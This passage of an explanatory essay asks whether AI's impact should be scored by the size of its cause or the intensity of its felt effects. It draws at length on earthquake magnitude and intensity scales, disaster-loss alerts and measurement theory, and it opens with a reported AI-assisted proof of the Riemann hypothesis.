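# Should AI impact be scored by the magnitude of the cause or the intensity of the felt effect?

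## What do magnitude and intensity mean?

Seismologists rate every earthquake in two ways. Magnitude is a single number for its size at the source. Intensity is a grade for its effects at one place, so one earthquake has many intensities. Anyone rating the impact of artificial intelligence (AI) faces a similar choice between the size of a cause and the effects people feel, and a mathematical proof from November 2026 shows how much the two can differ.

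On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's language model, Claude, had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how prime numbers, which are divisible only by one and themselves, are distributed among the whole numbers. Mathematicians had tried and failed to prove it for more than 160 years, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a correct proof (Yates 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. By the next day, independent mathematicians had run several proof-checkers on the code and confirmed that the steps were valid (Williams 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*).

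Mathematicians felt this at once. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, expects them to look back on the proof as the moment they realized that AI had overtaken humans in perhaps the hardest kind of mental work. Outside mathematics, cryptography is the obvious place to look for an effect, since some common encryption methods rely on large primes. The cryptographer Sophie Schmieg's short answer, in Key Material's *The Riemann hypothesis and cryptography* (2026), was that the proof means "nothing at all" for the field. It is hard to name anything a nurse or a bus driver did differently that week because of the proof.

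The day after the proof was announced, Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, called it as historic as an event can be. Romero and Schmieg disagree less than their words suggest, because Romero was rating the achievement and what it might lead to, while Schmieg was reporting the consequences in one field. Anyone giving the proof a single score out of ten would have to follow one of them or settle on a five, which describes neither the achievement nor its consequences.

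### The radio station and the receiver

In the 1930s, seismologists sometimes compared earthquakes by their intensity near the epicenter, the point on the surface above the source. But that intensity depends on the softness of the ground and the depth of the source as well as the size of the shock. Charles Richter, a seismologist at the California Institute of Technology, proposed rating shocks by the energy they release at the source, regardless of their effects at any one place. He made the proposal in the 1935 paper that opens his oral history, *Charles Richter* (1979). His colleague Harry Wood suggested the name "magnitude" to distinguish the new scale from existing intensity scales.

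In an interview reproduced in Bellis's *Charles Richter, Inventor of the Richter Magnitude Scale*, Richter compares magnitude to the power of a broadcasting station in kilowatts, and intensity to the strength of the signal at one receiver. The signal generally weakens with distance, but it also depends on the path it travels and on conditions at the receiver. A car radio under a bridge may pick up only hiss from a station that a kitchen radio a mile farther away receives perfectly, and a weak local station can drown out a strong distant one, though the output of each transmitter stays the same.

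Two earthquakes on the west coast of the United States behaved much like those two stations. The United States Geological Survey's guide *Earthquake Magnitude, Energy Release, and Shaking Intensity* compares the Northridge earthquake in California (magnitude 6.7) with the Nisqually earthquake in Washington State (magnitude 6.8). Northridge caused stronger shaking over a wider area because its source was 3 to 11 miles deep, compared with 30 to 36 miles for Nisqually. The type of ground also affects shaking. During the 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake, three instruments at about the same distance from the source recorded quite different shaking, with the least on bedrock and the most on soft mud.

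People often confuse the two measures. The University of Alaska describes callers who have heard of a magnitude 7 earthquake in the Aleutian Islands and ask what magnitude it was in Anchorage. That is like asking how many kilotons a bomb test in Nevada was in Alaska. The callers reasonably want to know how strongly the ground shook in Anchorage, which is what intensity measures.

The United States measures earthquake intensity on the Modified Mercalli scale, which Harry Wood and Frank Neumann published in 1931. Its twelve levels run from shaking that almost nobody notices to total destruction. USGS's *The Modified Mercalli Intensity Scale* explains that the lower levels are mostly based on what people feel and the higher ones on damage to buildings. For example, nearly everyone feels the shaking and many sleepers wake at level V, and chimneys fall at level VIII.

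Magnitude still helps in guessing intensity. *Earthquake Magnitude and Intensity*, a table from California State University, Northridge, pairs magnitudes of 5.0 to 5.9 with intensities of VI to VII near the epicenter, and magnitudes of 6.0 to 6.9 with VII to IX. The table is a crude cause-to-effect relation, meaning a rule that predicts the effect at a place from the size of the cause and local conditions. It covers only places near the epicenter, and even there it gives a range of intensities.

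### Cause, exposure, vulnerability, effect

The harm an earthquake does depends partly on whether people are nearby. According to USGS's *The Richter Magnitude Scale* (1989), an earthquake that kills many people in a crowded area may have the same magnitude as one that only frightens wildlife in a remote area. Disaster risk specialists therefore use two quantities in addition to the cause, which they call the hazard, to explain the harm.

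Exposure is the people and things within reach of an event. *Exposure* (2017), from the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), measures it by, for example, the number of people or the types of assets in an area. Vulnerability is how badly a cause of a given strength harms what is exposed. UNDRR's *Vulnerability* (2017) defines it as the physical, social, economic and environmental conditions that make a person, community or system more susceptible to a hazard. Both terms also apply to a technology, where the exposed people are those it reaches.

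A power cut is a familiar example of all four. Suppose a cable fails and one district loses electricity for four hours. The size of the cause is the length of the cut and the power lost, which the utility can read off its instruments. The exposed customers are those the cable feeds, including a few thousand homes, an ice cream shop and a small hospital, but not the streets across the river, which are on another line. Vulnerability varies by customer because the hospital has a generator and the shop does not. The effect is that the shop throws out its stock, the hospital's lights flicker, most families go to bed early, and nobody across the river notices. An engineer deciding which cable to replace might want the size of the cut. The shop's insurer wants the value of the ruined stock, and cannot work that out from the size of the cut without knowing who was on the cable and who had a generator.

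PreventionWeb's *Exposure*, a page on the United Nations' disaster-risk site, describes Lekima and Haiyan, two Category 5 typhoons that formed in the northwest Pacific within weeks of each other in 2013. Lekima's winds peaked at around 240 kilometers per hour, and it had no impact on people or property. Haiyan's winds reached 315 kilometers per hour, and it affected 11 million people and caused more than 6,000 casualties. The comparison is imperfect because Haiyan was stronger, but a storm of Lekima's strength would certainly have done damage if it had hit a city, so Lekima was harmless because of its path. In the most extreme events, exposure also seems to matter more than vulnerability. PreventionWeb gives the example of the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, which put everyone in its way at risk whatever their income or class.

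Vulnerability also complicates intensity. If a weak wall falls and a strong wall beside it stands, the ground under both shook equally. The Mercalli scale accounts for this by including construction quality in its levels. In CSUN's version, level VII means negligible damage in well-designed buildings, slight to moderate damage in ordinary ones and considerable damage in poorly built ones. An observer who knows how the buildings were constructed can therefore infer the strength of the shaking from the damage. A grade for the effects of AI would need something similar, because the same tool may barely affect one translator's income and eliminate another's.

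The Riemann proof exposes a small group, the people who work on number theory and related problems. Within that group, a doctoral student whose thesis aimed at partial results toward the hypothesis is far more vulnerable than a professor who mostly teaches calculus.

### What arithmetic a scale permits

People add up and average the numbers on a scale, but not every scale supports that. The standard account of scales comes from the psychologist S. S. Stevens. A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science had argued for seven years over whether anyone can measure human sensation, such as how loud a tone seems. Stevens (1946) responded in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* that measurement, broadly, means assigning numerals to things according to rules, and that different rules produce different kinds of scale, of which he distinguished four.

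| Scale | What the numbers convey | Example | Arithmetic that it permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Which class a thing belongs to | Numbers on football players | Counting cases, finding the most common class |
| Ordinal | Rank order | Hardness of minerals | Also medians and percentiles |
| Interval | Rank order with equal steps, from an arbitrary zero | Temperature in Celsius, calendar dates | Also differences, means and standard deviations |
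| Ratio | Equal steps from a true zero | Length, weight, elapsed time, counts | Also ratios ("twice as much") and logarithms |

His test is to change the numbers in a way that preserves the information in the scale and see whether a statistic still picks out the same thing. An ordinal scale carries information only about order, so any relabeling that keeps the order is allowed. After such a relabeling, the median still picks out the same thing, but the mean may not.

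The mineral scale shows why. In 1812 the German geologist Friedrich Mohs chose ten minerals as anchors, the examples that fix what each level means, and ranked them by which could scratch which, from talc at 1 to diamond at 10. The steps between them are very uneven. On an instrument that measures hardness directly, quartz (Mohs 7) scores 100, corundum (9) scores 400 and diamond (10) scores 1,500. Suppose one bag holds two quartz crystals and a diamond, and another holds three corundum crystals. The mean Mohs number is 8 for the first bag and 9 for the second, so the corundum looks harder on average. On the instrument the means are about 567 and 400, so the first bag looks harder. The median is higher for the corundum on both scales, at 9 against 7 on the Mohs scale and 400 against 100 on the instrument.

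Modified Mercalli intensity is also ordinal. USGS calls it an arbitrary ranking without a mathematical basis, so a town at VI and a town at X do not strictly average to VIII. A panel that rates AI's impact from one to ten and reports the mean also risks treating ranks as measured quantities.

Interval scales have equal steps but an arbitrary zero, so their ratios are not meaningful. A day at 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as warm as a day at 10, since the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. Ratio scales have a true zero, so one value can be twice another. Time can be measured on either kind of scale. Calendar dates are on an interval scale, so the year 2000 is not twice the year 1000, but durations are on a ratio scale, so a ten-year delay is twice as long as a five-year one.

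Statisticians have never fully accepted Stevens's rules. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson object that people who apply the four types ignore the early criticisms and decades of later work on data analysis. Stevens was less strict than his reputation suggests. He conceded that averaging ordinal data often gives useful results and saw no good reason to forbid it. But he warned that such averages go wrong to the extent that the steps between ranks are unequal, as the two bags of minerals show.

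### Logarithmic scales

Richter's magnitude scale is logarithmic, so each step up multiplies the measured quantity by a fixed factor. If a needle swings 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 millimeters, the base-10 logarithms are 0, 1, 2 and 3. An earthquake of magnitude 6.3 produces waves with ten times the amplitude of a 5.3 at the same distance, and it releases about 32 times the energy. Compared with a 4.3, its waves have 100 times the amplitude (10 × 10), and it releases roughly 1,000 times the energy (32 × 32).

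Averaging magnitudes is also misleading because the scale is logarithmic. The mean of magnitudes 4 and 6 is 5, but their amplitudes are 10,000 and 1,000,000 in arbitrary units, and the mean of those is 505,000, which corresponds to magnitude 5.7. The larger event supplies nearly all of the total amplitude. A magnitude 6 event has a thousand times the amplitude of a magnitude 3 event, not twice, because each step multiplies the amplitude by ten.

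Stevens held that only ratio scales properly allow logarithms. Anyone who wants each level of an AI "Richter scale" to stand for ten times the impact of the one below therefore has to name the quantity that grows tenfold, such as dollars, hours of work or people affected. Without one, the levels are only ranked, like the minerals on Mohs's hardness scale, and calling the scale logarithmic adds nothing that anyone could check.

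### Why forecasters have to choose

Forecasters especially need that check. A forecast question is useful only if it has a clear rule, fixed in advance, for deciding the outcome. For AI, the rule can be based on capability, meaning what a system can do when tested, whether or not anyone uses it. It can also be based on felt effects, meaning the changes that people, firms or institutions in a given place or occupation undergo because of AI.

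The Riemann hypothesis was an unusually clear question about AI capability. In August 2026, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reported that neither humans nor AI had made progress on it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that a week before the proof arrived, forecasters still expected it around 2035. Their forecast was off by about nine years, and they could know this within a day of the announcement.

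A question about the effects has no such moment. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who said after the announcement that "we don't even know why the theorem is true", and no human has read all 17 million lines. Number theorists may need years to extract an explanation they can teach and build on. A forecaster who expected the proof in 2035 and a changed discipline in 2040 could turn out badly wrong about the first date and right about the second. A forecaster asked only when AI would "transform mathematics" could not be scored until somebody decided whether a checked proof was enough or whether mathematicians' working lives had to change, and by how much.

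## Why do seismologists keep both scales?

Seismologists keep both scales because magnitude measures the size of an earthquake, while intensity describes its effects in a particular place. Instruments can give the magnitude within minutes, even if the earthquake struck an empty desert, but assessing intensity from damage requires buildings and people to observe them. Seismologists also use each scale to estimate the other. Old written accounts of toppled walls help them estimate the size of earthquakes that struck before seismographs existed, and a new earthquake's magnitude helps them estimate how hard the ground shook in towns that have not yet sent reports.

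### A scale that needed no instruments

Intensity came first because an observer can grade the effects of an earthquake without any equipment. Musson and Cecić (2011), in *Intensity and Intensity Scales*, date the earliest recognizable use of intensity to 1828, but it became widespread only in the last quarter of the nineteenth century. The first scale in international use was the ten-level Rossi-Forel scale of 1883. According to Musson, Grünthal and Stucchi (2010), in *The comparison of macroseismic intensity scales*, the seismologist Charles Davison had counted 39 scales by 1933, with three to twelve levels each.

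Giuseppe Mercalli's 1902 scale kept the ten levels of the Rossi-Forel scale and described each more fully. At level 5 on the older scale, everyone feels the shock, furniture and beds move, and some bells ring. Mercalli added that few people outdoors notice it, sleepers wake, doors rattle and clocks stop.

Two years later Adolfo Cancani extended the scale to twelve levels by adding "catastrophe" and "enormous catastrophe" for very strong earthquakes. He also gave each level a peak ground acceleration, a measure of how violently the ground changes speed. This early attempt to attach a physical quantity to a scale of effects did not work well. Cancani described each level in only a word or two, so an observer could not match a damaged town to one of them. The accelerations were also uncertain. Richter (1935), in *An Instrumental Earthquake Magnitude Scale*, cites Cancani's lower limit for level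 IV as 1,000 milligals, about a thousandth of the acceleration of gravity, while another seismologist put the lower limit of the same level on the older scales at 600. Richter also pointed out that what people feel does not depend on acceleration alone, because they are less likely to notice slow waves. During the Long Beach earthquake of 1933, an observer about 470 kilometers away felt nothing but saw a chandelier sway.

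August Sieberg turned Cancani's outline into a usable scale in 1912 by writing a long description for each level. His description of level 5 fills a paragraph and includes branches swaying as in a moderate wind and stopped pendulum clocks starting again. Harry Wood and Frank Neumann translated and condensed a later version of Sieberg's text in 1931 and called the result Modified Mercalli. The standard American scale is therefore named after Mercalli, whose own scale had ten levels and very different wording. Richter overhauled it again in 1956. He knew his version should be called the Richter scale, but journalists already used that name for magnitude, so he kept Mercalli's. Several incompatible scales now share the name, and in many papers it is hard to tell which one the writer used.

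Japan has taken Cancani's idea much further. Since 1996 the Japan Meteorological Agency has computed intensity from instruments instead of from observed effects. Before then, the level 5 boundary on a Japanese map enclosed the area where people had found damaged property. It now encloses the area where the ground moved enough, in theory, to damage houses, and the map doesn't show whether any were damaged. Musson and colleagues object that intensity is by definition a classification of observed effects. The Japanese figure is still useful because it arrives quickly and doesn't require witnesses, but it is a prediction labelled as an observation. Converting AI test scores into "jobs affected" and publishing the result as a measure of effects would also present a prediction as an observation.

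### People, buildings and ground

European seismologists kept grading earthquakes by their observed effects and tried to do so more carefully. The most detailed result is the *European Macroseismic Scale 1998* (Grünthal, 1998), which took a working group of seismologists and engineers almost ten years. The scale lists effects on people, then objects, then buildings, and the useful evidence changes at higher levels. At level IV, many people indoors feel the earthquake and a few wake. At level VI, many are frightened and run outside, and at level IX there is general panic. From level X upward, the scale lists only damage to buildings, presumably because people's reactions no longer distinguish one level from the next.

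Older scales also used effects on the ground, such as cracks and landslides, especially at the highest levels. Seismologists have since learned that these effects depend heavily on other conditions, such as how wet the ground already was. The European scale moves them to a separate section, and USGS now gives less weight to many of Wood and Neumann's criteria for level X and above. The most widely used version of the Modified Mercalli scale, from 1993, also drops people's reactions as criteria above level IV, apart from loss of balance.

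Different parts of the twelve-level scale therefore rest on different kinds of evidence. Grünthal concedes that in practice there are only eight to ten levels. Level I means nobody noticed anything, levels XI and XII are hard to tell apart, and level XII describes effects that nobody expects to occur. The working group kept all twelve because renumbering would have caused confusion with earlier records.

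The European scale's main innovation is its treatment of buildings. Every building belongs to one of six vulnerability classes, from A (weakest) to F (strongest), and damage runs from grade 1 (hairline cracks and a little fallen plaster) to grade 5 (near or total collapse). Earlier scales based a building's strength on its type of construction alone, whereas the European classes also depend on workmanship, state of repair and regularity of shape. The table gives the damage that defines the middle and upper levels.

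| Level | Class A | Class B | Class C | Class D | Class E | Class F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VI | many grade 1, few grade 2 | many grade 1, few grade 2 | few grade 1 | – | – | – |
| VII | many grade 3, few grade 4 | many grade 2, few grade 3 | few grade 2 | few grade 1 | – | – |
| VIII | many grade 4, few grade 5 | many grade 3, few grade 4 | many grade 2, few grade 3 | few grade 2 | – | – |
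| IX | many grade 5 | many grade 4, few grade 5 | many grade 3, few grade 4 | many grade 2, few grade 3 | few grade 2 | – |
| X | most grade 5 | many grade 5 | many grade 4, few grade 5 | many grade 3, few grade 4 | many grade 2, few grade 3 | few grade 2 |

Suppose a surveyor finds large cracks in most walls of many houses, which counts as grade 3 damage. If the houses are in class A, the village is at level VII. If they are in class C, the same damage puts it at level IX, because stronger walls take stronger shaking to crack. The scale also defines "few", "many" and "most" numerically, whereas earlier scales often described an effect as if every building or person would show it.

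The scale allows for weak buildings in this way but not for soft soil, because soft soil is part of the reason the ground shook so strongly, while a weak wall affects only how much damage followed. Grünthal adds that seismologists use intensity to discover where soil amplifies shaking, which they could not do if they had already corrected for it. A scale of AI's effects would need a similar decision about which local conditions to correct for. For example, an observer who wants to learn why AI changes one hospital more than another should not begin by adjusting the scores for differences between hospitals.

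### Richter's local magnitude

Intensity was of little use for comparing earthquakes in southern California, where many shocks occurred in almost unpopulated districts and others under the sea. In his 1935 paper, Richter wanted a way to separate large, moderate and small shocks using instruments alone. He did not expect or need precision.

A seismograph needle can swing as widely for a small shock nearby as for a large one far away, so you can't tell the size of the source from the swing alone. Richter assumed that if one earthquake produces three times the swing of another at one distance, it does so at every distance. For example, if shock A swings the needle 5 millimeters at 75 kilometers and 2 millimeters at 200 kilometers, and shock B swings it 15 millimeters at 75 kilometers, then shock B should swing it 6 millimeters at 200 kilometers.

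Richter tested this on the shocks of January 1932 by plotting the logarithm of each swing against distance. The curves for different earthquakes came out roughly parallel, as the assumption required, and he combined them into one. He then defined a reference earthquake, magnitude 0, as one that would swing a standard seismometer by a thousandth of a millimeter at 100 kilometers. The combined curve gives the swing that this reference earthquake would produce at other distances. Local magnitude compares the two swings:

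M_L = log₁₀ A − log₁₀ A₀

Here A is the largest swing on the record and A₀ is the swing of the reference earthquake at the same distance, both in millimeters. In Richter's own example, a station 225 kilometers away records a swing of 5 millimeters. The logarithm of 5 is 0.70, and his table gives −3.68 for log A₀ at that distance, so the magnitude is 0.70 − (−3.68) = 4.38.

Richter's method is useful only if recordings from different stations give nearly the same magnitude for the same shock. On February 15, 1932, six stations between 39 and 345 kilometers from one shock recorded swings ranging from 0.2 to 6 millimeters, a factor of 30. The magnitudes Richter calculated from them all lay between 3.13 and 3.54.

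The zero point of Richter's scale is arbitrary. Richter would have preferred a scale in physical units but thought the data then were too poor. The seismologist Susan Hough told Roos, in an article for History.com, that Richter set zero at the smallest earthquake that instruments could ordinarily record at the surface, and that the numbers "don't mean anything" in themselves. Magnitudes are informative only when compared with each other.

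Each unit of magnitude is by definition a tenfold increase in amplitude, but the increase in energy is a finding, which seismologists have revised. Richter first assumed that energy grows with the square of the amplitude, so each unit would mean 100 times the energy. The later relation between energy E, in ergs, and magnitude M is log₁₀ E = 1.5M + 11.8. Each added unit of magnitude therefore multiplies the energy by 10 to the power of 1.5, or about 32.

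### Saturation and the moment magnitude scale

Richter's scale has no upper limit in theory, but in practice its values level off for large earthquakes. Hanks and Kanamori (1979), in *A Moment Magnitude Scale*, observed that local magnitudes in southern California appeared to top out near 7. A second common scale, based on waves that travel through the Earth's interior, also topped out near 7, and a third, based on surface waves, at about 8.3. Beyond these limits, larger earthquakes did not get higher magnitudes, an effect called saturation.

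Some magnitude scales saturate in very large earthquakes because each measures waves in a narrow range of periods, around one second for local magnitude. A very large earthquake differs from a large one mostly because it breaks a longer stretch of fault, and most of the additional energy goes into longer-period waves outside that range. Similarly, a freight train of a hundred cars rattles for longer than a train of twenty but hardly any louder, so it is hard to judge a train's length by its loudness. Test scores for AI systems also saturate once the best systems answer almost every question correctly.

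Seismologists needed a quantity that keeps growing with the whole fault. They chose seismic moment, which is the stiffness of the rock multiplied by the area of fault that slipped and the average distance it slipped. Hiroo Kanamori had shown in 1977 how to get from moment to magnitude. In shallow earthquakes the energy radiated is roughly a constant fraction of the moment, about one part in 20,000, so he estimated energy from moment and then ran the energy relation backward to find the magnitude. Hanks and Kanamori noticed that existing formulas for local and surface-wave magnitude almost coincided with the result, and combined them into one:

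M = ⅔ log₁₀ M₀ − 10.7

The Kern County, California, earthquake of July 1952 had a seismic moment (M₀) of 2 × 10²⁷ dyne-centimeters. Moment magnitude is two-thirds of the base-10 logarithm of M₀, minus 10.7, which gives 7.5 for this earthquake. Its local magnitude was 7.2, even after a later calculation raised it. Hanks and Kanamori attributed the difference to saturation.

The new quantity also changed the order of past earthquakes. On the local scale, the 1948 Desert Hot Springs earthquake (6.5) was slightly larger than the 1940 Imperial Valley earthquake (6.4), yet Imperial Valley had about 30 times the moment. Its one-second waves were unusually weak for its size. On the moment scale, Imperial Valley rates 7.0 and Desert Hot Springs 6.0. The 1906 San Francisco earthquake, which Richter thought might have reached magnitude 8 or more, rates 7.7, below the usual threshold for a "great" earthquake.

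An earthquake has a single magnitude only once seismologists agree on what magnitude measures. They took more than forty years to move from Richter's scale, based on the swing of a seismograph needle, to one that reflects the whole earthquake source, and they had far better instruments than anyone has for AI. The designers of an AI magnitude scale should expect their first choice of quantity to fail somewhere, most likely for the largest events. Hanks and Kanamori could repair the earthquake scale and keep most of the existing record because their moment formula agreed closely with the old scales in the range where those still worked.

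### Darfield and Christchurch

Two earthquakes in New Zealand, less than six months apart, show what each scale contributes. The first struck near Darfield on September 4, 2010. It was the most damaging in New Zealand since 1931 but killed nobody, according to *Magnitude 7.2* by GeoNet, the country's earthquake monitoring service. The second struck close to Christchurch on February 22, 2011, and killed 185 people, according to NZHistory's *Christchurch earthquake kills 185*.

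| | Darfield, 2010 | Christchurch, 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | 7.1 | 6.2 |
| Depth | 10 km | 5 km |
| Distance of epicenter from the city | 40 km | within 10 km |
| Local time | 4:35 am | 12:51 pm |
| Highest intensity anywhere | VIII | IX |
| Shaking in the city center, against design strength | 50–60% | about 150% |
| Deaths | 0 | 185 |

Agencies differ slightly on the magnitudes. GeoNet now lists Darfield as 7.2, and USGS's *M 6.1* gives 7.0 for Darfield and 6.1 for Christchurch. The 0.9 difference between the USGS figures means Darfield had about eight times the wave amplitude and 22 times the energy.

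In Christchurch, the smaller February earthquake caused much stronger shaking than the larger September one. The Earthquake Engineering Research Institute, an American professional body, compared the shaking in the city center with the strength that current building codes required. The September shaking reached 50 to 60 percent of that strength, and the February shaking exceeded it by about half. GeoNet's *M 6.2 Christchurch Tue, Feb 22 2011* attributes the difference to the February earthquake's shallow source and short distance from the city. Maps compared by the geology blog all-geo (2011) show intense shaking over a much wider region in September, whereas the strongest shaking in February was clustered in Christchurch.

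The two earthquakes' highest intensities, VIII and IX, are only one level apart. QuakeScan's *M 7.0*, which relays USGS data, gives the first figure, and USGS gives the second. Each earthquake reached its maximum in a different place, and the death toll depended on the intensity where people were.

Vulnerability and timing account for much of the rest. Both earthquakes brought down old unreinforced masonry buildings in the center of Christchurch, but in September the streets were deserted. Two collapsed office buildings caused more than 130 of the deaths in February. GeoNet thinks that the Darfield earthquake would almost certainly have killed many people at a busy time of day. A death toll therefore depends on the hour as well as the shaking, and a rating based on deaths alone would have given Darfield a zero. Seismologists treat Darfield as the main shock because its magnitude was larger,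 and the deadlier February earthquake as one of its aftershocks.

### Predicting intensity from magnitude

Because the two scales measure different things, seismologists can study how an earthquake's magnitude affects its intensity. Richter began this in the same 1935 paper, by collecting the distances at which people had reported each intensity.

| Magnitude | Reach of level VII (damage) | Reach of level IV | Reach of any felt shaking |
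|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | none | near the epicenter | about 30 km |
| 5.0 | a few km | about 90 km | about 130 km |
| Slightly above 6 | about 25 km | about 250 km | about 300 km |

Seismologists now fit equations to such data from past earthquakes. A simple one is I = a + bM − c log₁₀ R + S, where I is the intensity at a place, M is the magnitude, R is the distance from the source, S is an allowance for local soil, and a, b and c are the fitted constants. Suppose, only for illustration, that b is 1.5 and c is 3. Darfield's greater magnitude adds 1.5 × 0.9, or about 1.4 levels. Its source was about 41 kilometers from Christchurch, counting depth as well as distance across the map, and the February source was about 11. The February earthquake's shorter distance adds 3 × log₁₀(41/11), or about 1.7 levels. The smaller earthquake is therefore about a third of a level more intense in the city,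 although measurements in the city center suggest that the real gap was wider.

ShakeMap, a USGS system, applies relations of this kind automatically. USGS's *PAGER* (2010) describes the steps. The system collects the earthquake's magnitude and location, along with any instrument readings and public reports from the area. It uses the slope of the land to estimate how much the soil at each place will amplify the shaking, since soft sediment tends to lie in flat areas. It adds the position and size of the fault when they become known, because a large earthquake breaks many kilometers of fault and a town may be much closer to the break than to the epicenter. It then calculates the ground motion across the region and converts it into a map of intensities.

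The public reports come from "Did You Feel It?", an online USGS questionnaire that asks people what they noticed. ShakeMap uses their answers to correct its predictions, weighting reports, instruments and equations by how uncertain each is. The method has gaps where few people live. In New Zealand, GeoNet received more than 6,000 reports of the Darfield earthquake but warns that its estimates for thinly populated areas are not very accurate. Its questionnaire also cannot grade shaking above level 8, and engineers usually assign levels above 9 after inspecting buildings.

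Social media may fill some of the gaps. The Seismological Society of America's *Study Applies AI to Social Media Posts to Estimate Earthquake Ground Shaking* (2025) describes how S. Mostafa Mousavi of Harvard University and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google language model, 84 posts about seven earthquakes in the United States, Taiwan and Japan. The posts included text, images and videos with sounds such as rattling objects, and the model estimated a Mercalli intensity from each. Its estimates matched "Did You Feel It?" data and estimates from seismograms well. Mousavi cautions that researchers still need to understand the biases in what people post and to locate posts more precisely. The team also found that the model seemed to have learned a simplified version of how magnitude, distance and intensity are related. That is impressive, but it leaves unclear how much the estimates came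 from the shaking in the videos and how much from other information about the earthquakes. With only 84 posts, the study shows little more than that the method is promising.

### From intensity to losses

Emergency agencies need to know how much help to send, which depends on more than the intensity of the shaking. PAGER, the USGS system for rapid impact estimates, combines an intensity map with data on where people live, in squares one kilometer wide. It then applies loss models for each country, based on past earthquakes there, because the same shaking kills more people where buildings collapse easily. PAGER can usually get from magnitude through intensity, exposure and vulnerability to estimated losses within half an hour. Agencies need to sort earthquakes this quickly because USGS locates more than 30,000 a year, and only about 25 of them cause significant damage, injuries or deaths.

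PAGER's alerts once depended on magnitude and location, or on the number of people exposed to shaking. In *Earthquake impact scale*, Wald, Jaiswal, Marano and colleagues (2011) proposed four color-coded alert levels based on estimated losses instead.

| Alert | Estimated deaths | Estimated economic losses | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 | under $1 million | none needed |
| Yellow | 1–99 | $1 million–$100 million | local or regional |
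| Orange | 100–999 | $100 million–$1 billion | national |
| Red | 1,000 or more | $1 billion or more | international |

The alert uses two measures, deaths and financial losses, because earthquakes do different kinds of harm in different places. Deaths and homelessness drive the response where buildings collapse easily, while the main impact is often financial where building codes are strict. Each measure gets its own color, and the higher one sets the alert; the two are never added or averaged. For the magnitude 8.8 earthquake in Chile in 2010, the estimated losses were red and the estimated deaths orange, so the alert was red. Each alert level is also tied to a decision about whether to send help and from how far away.

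PAGER's estimates are rough. Wald, Jaiswal and colleagues (2012) checked 16 alerts of yellow or higher from the system's first ten months in *Impact-Based Earthquake Alerts with the U.S. Geological Survey's PAGER System*. The first alert had the right color six times, was too high five times and too low five times. After revisions, the color was right nine times, too high six times and too low once. No alert was off by more than one color. The most damaging cause of error was a poor choice of equation for predicting ground motion, followed by wrong depths, wrong locations and initial magnitudes that were too high. PAGER also issued 707 green alerts in the same period. Wald and colleagues consider many of these very valuable because they spared responders needless attention to earthquakes, often of large magnitude.

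This is the best-developed cause-to-effect relation that any field offers as a model for AI, and it predicts the alert color of a serious event correctly only a little more than half the time. It reached that accuracy with decades of measured magnitudes and a calibration archive of about 6,000 mapped earthquakes. Predicting the effects of AI from its capabilities would require a comparable archive that records the cause and the effects separately for each case.

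### Common misreadings

The scales' names add to the confusion between them. Newspapers still write "Richter scale" when the figure is a moment magnitude, and the forecaster Nate Silver has borrowed the name for a ranking of technologies by importance. People also say "Mercalli scale" as if Mercalli's 1902 version were still in use, or credit him with the idea of intensity, which was more than seventy years old by then.

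A more serious mistake is to read magnitude as a measure of damage. Richter had a clear counterexample in 1935. The Long Beach earthquake of March 1933 and a Nevada earthquake that June both rated 6.2, and in both, damaging shaking of level VII reached about 25 kilometers. Long Beach, a city, suffered far more damage than the sparsely settled country around the Nevada epicenter. Damage also depends on earlier shaking. That October, a magnitude 5.0 aftershock near Long Beach caused considerable minor damage, mostly in buildings that the March earthquake had already weakened.

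No magnitude scale has a maximum, though many people believe that magnitude stops at 10, perhaps partly because some older intensity scales had ten levels. The Earth's rock and faults limit how large an earthquake can be. Hanks and Kanamori suggested that California earthquakes may not exceed about 8.0, because the rock there breaks only to a depth of 15 to 20 kilometers and along faults no more than several hundred kilometers long. The earthquake that caused the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, on a different kind of fault, reached 9.1.

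People can make the opposite error with intensity, because its levels look like quantities. Seismologists traditionally wrote them in Roman numerals to discourage decimals, and Musson and colleagues suggest that letters from A to L would work as well. There are no values between levels 5 and 6, and a level 5 on one scale cannot be "slightly higher" than a level 5 on another. The choice of grader often affects the level more than the choice of scale. When researchers combine records from two scales, the best practice is to regrade the original descriptions, which is possible only if somebody kept them.

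## What did a single index of eruption size leave out?

Volcanologists estimate the size of an eruption from whatever evidence remains, which may be a thick layer of ash or only a few lines by a distant observer, because they have nothing like a seismograph to measure it. In *Volcanic Explosivity Index (VEI)*, Chris Newhall and Stephen Self (1982) proposed turning this mixed evidence into one rating from 0 to 8. They called the index a "semiquantitative compromise" between poor data and the needs of researchers who wanted to study past eruptions, and they rated more than 8,000 eruptions with it.

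The VEI measures the size of an eruption at its source, as magnitude does for an earthquake. Other researchers soon used it to estimate effects, especially on climate, but it was a poor guide.

### How the index works

The main criterion is the volume of tephra, the ash and rock fragments that an eruption throws out. Lava doesn't count. Each level from 3 upward starts at ten times the volume of the level below, while level 1 covers a hundredfold range. The table also shows how often eruptions of each level occur, calculated from the daily rates in *Global time-size distribution of volcanic eruptions on Earth* (Papale, 2018). Those rates are based on the better-recorded part of a database of 9,517 eruptions.

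| VEI | Tephra volume | Height of ash column | Average gap between eruptions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | under 10,000 m³ | under 100 m | 61 days | Most Hawaiian lava flows |
| 1 | from 10,000 m³ | 100 m–1 km | 26 days | – |
| 2 | from 1 million m³ | 1–5 km | 24 days | – |
| 3 | from 10 million m³ | 3–15 km | 80 days | Nevado del Ruiz, 1985 |
| 4 | from 0.1 km³ | 10–25 km | 1.8 years | Eyjafjallajökull, 2010 |
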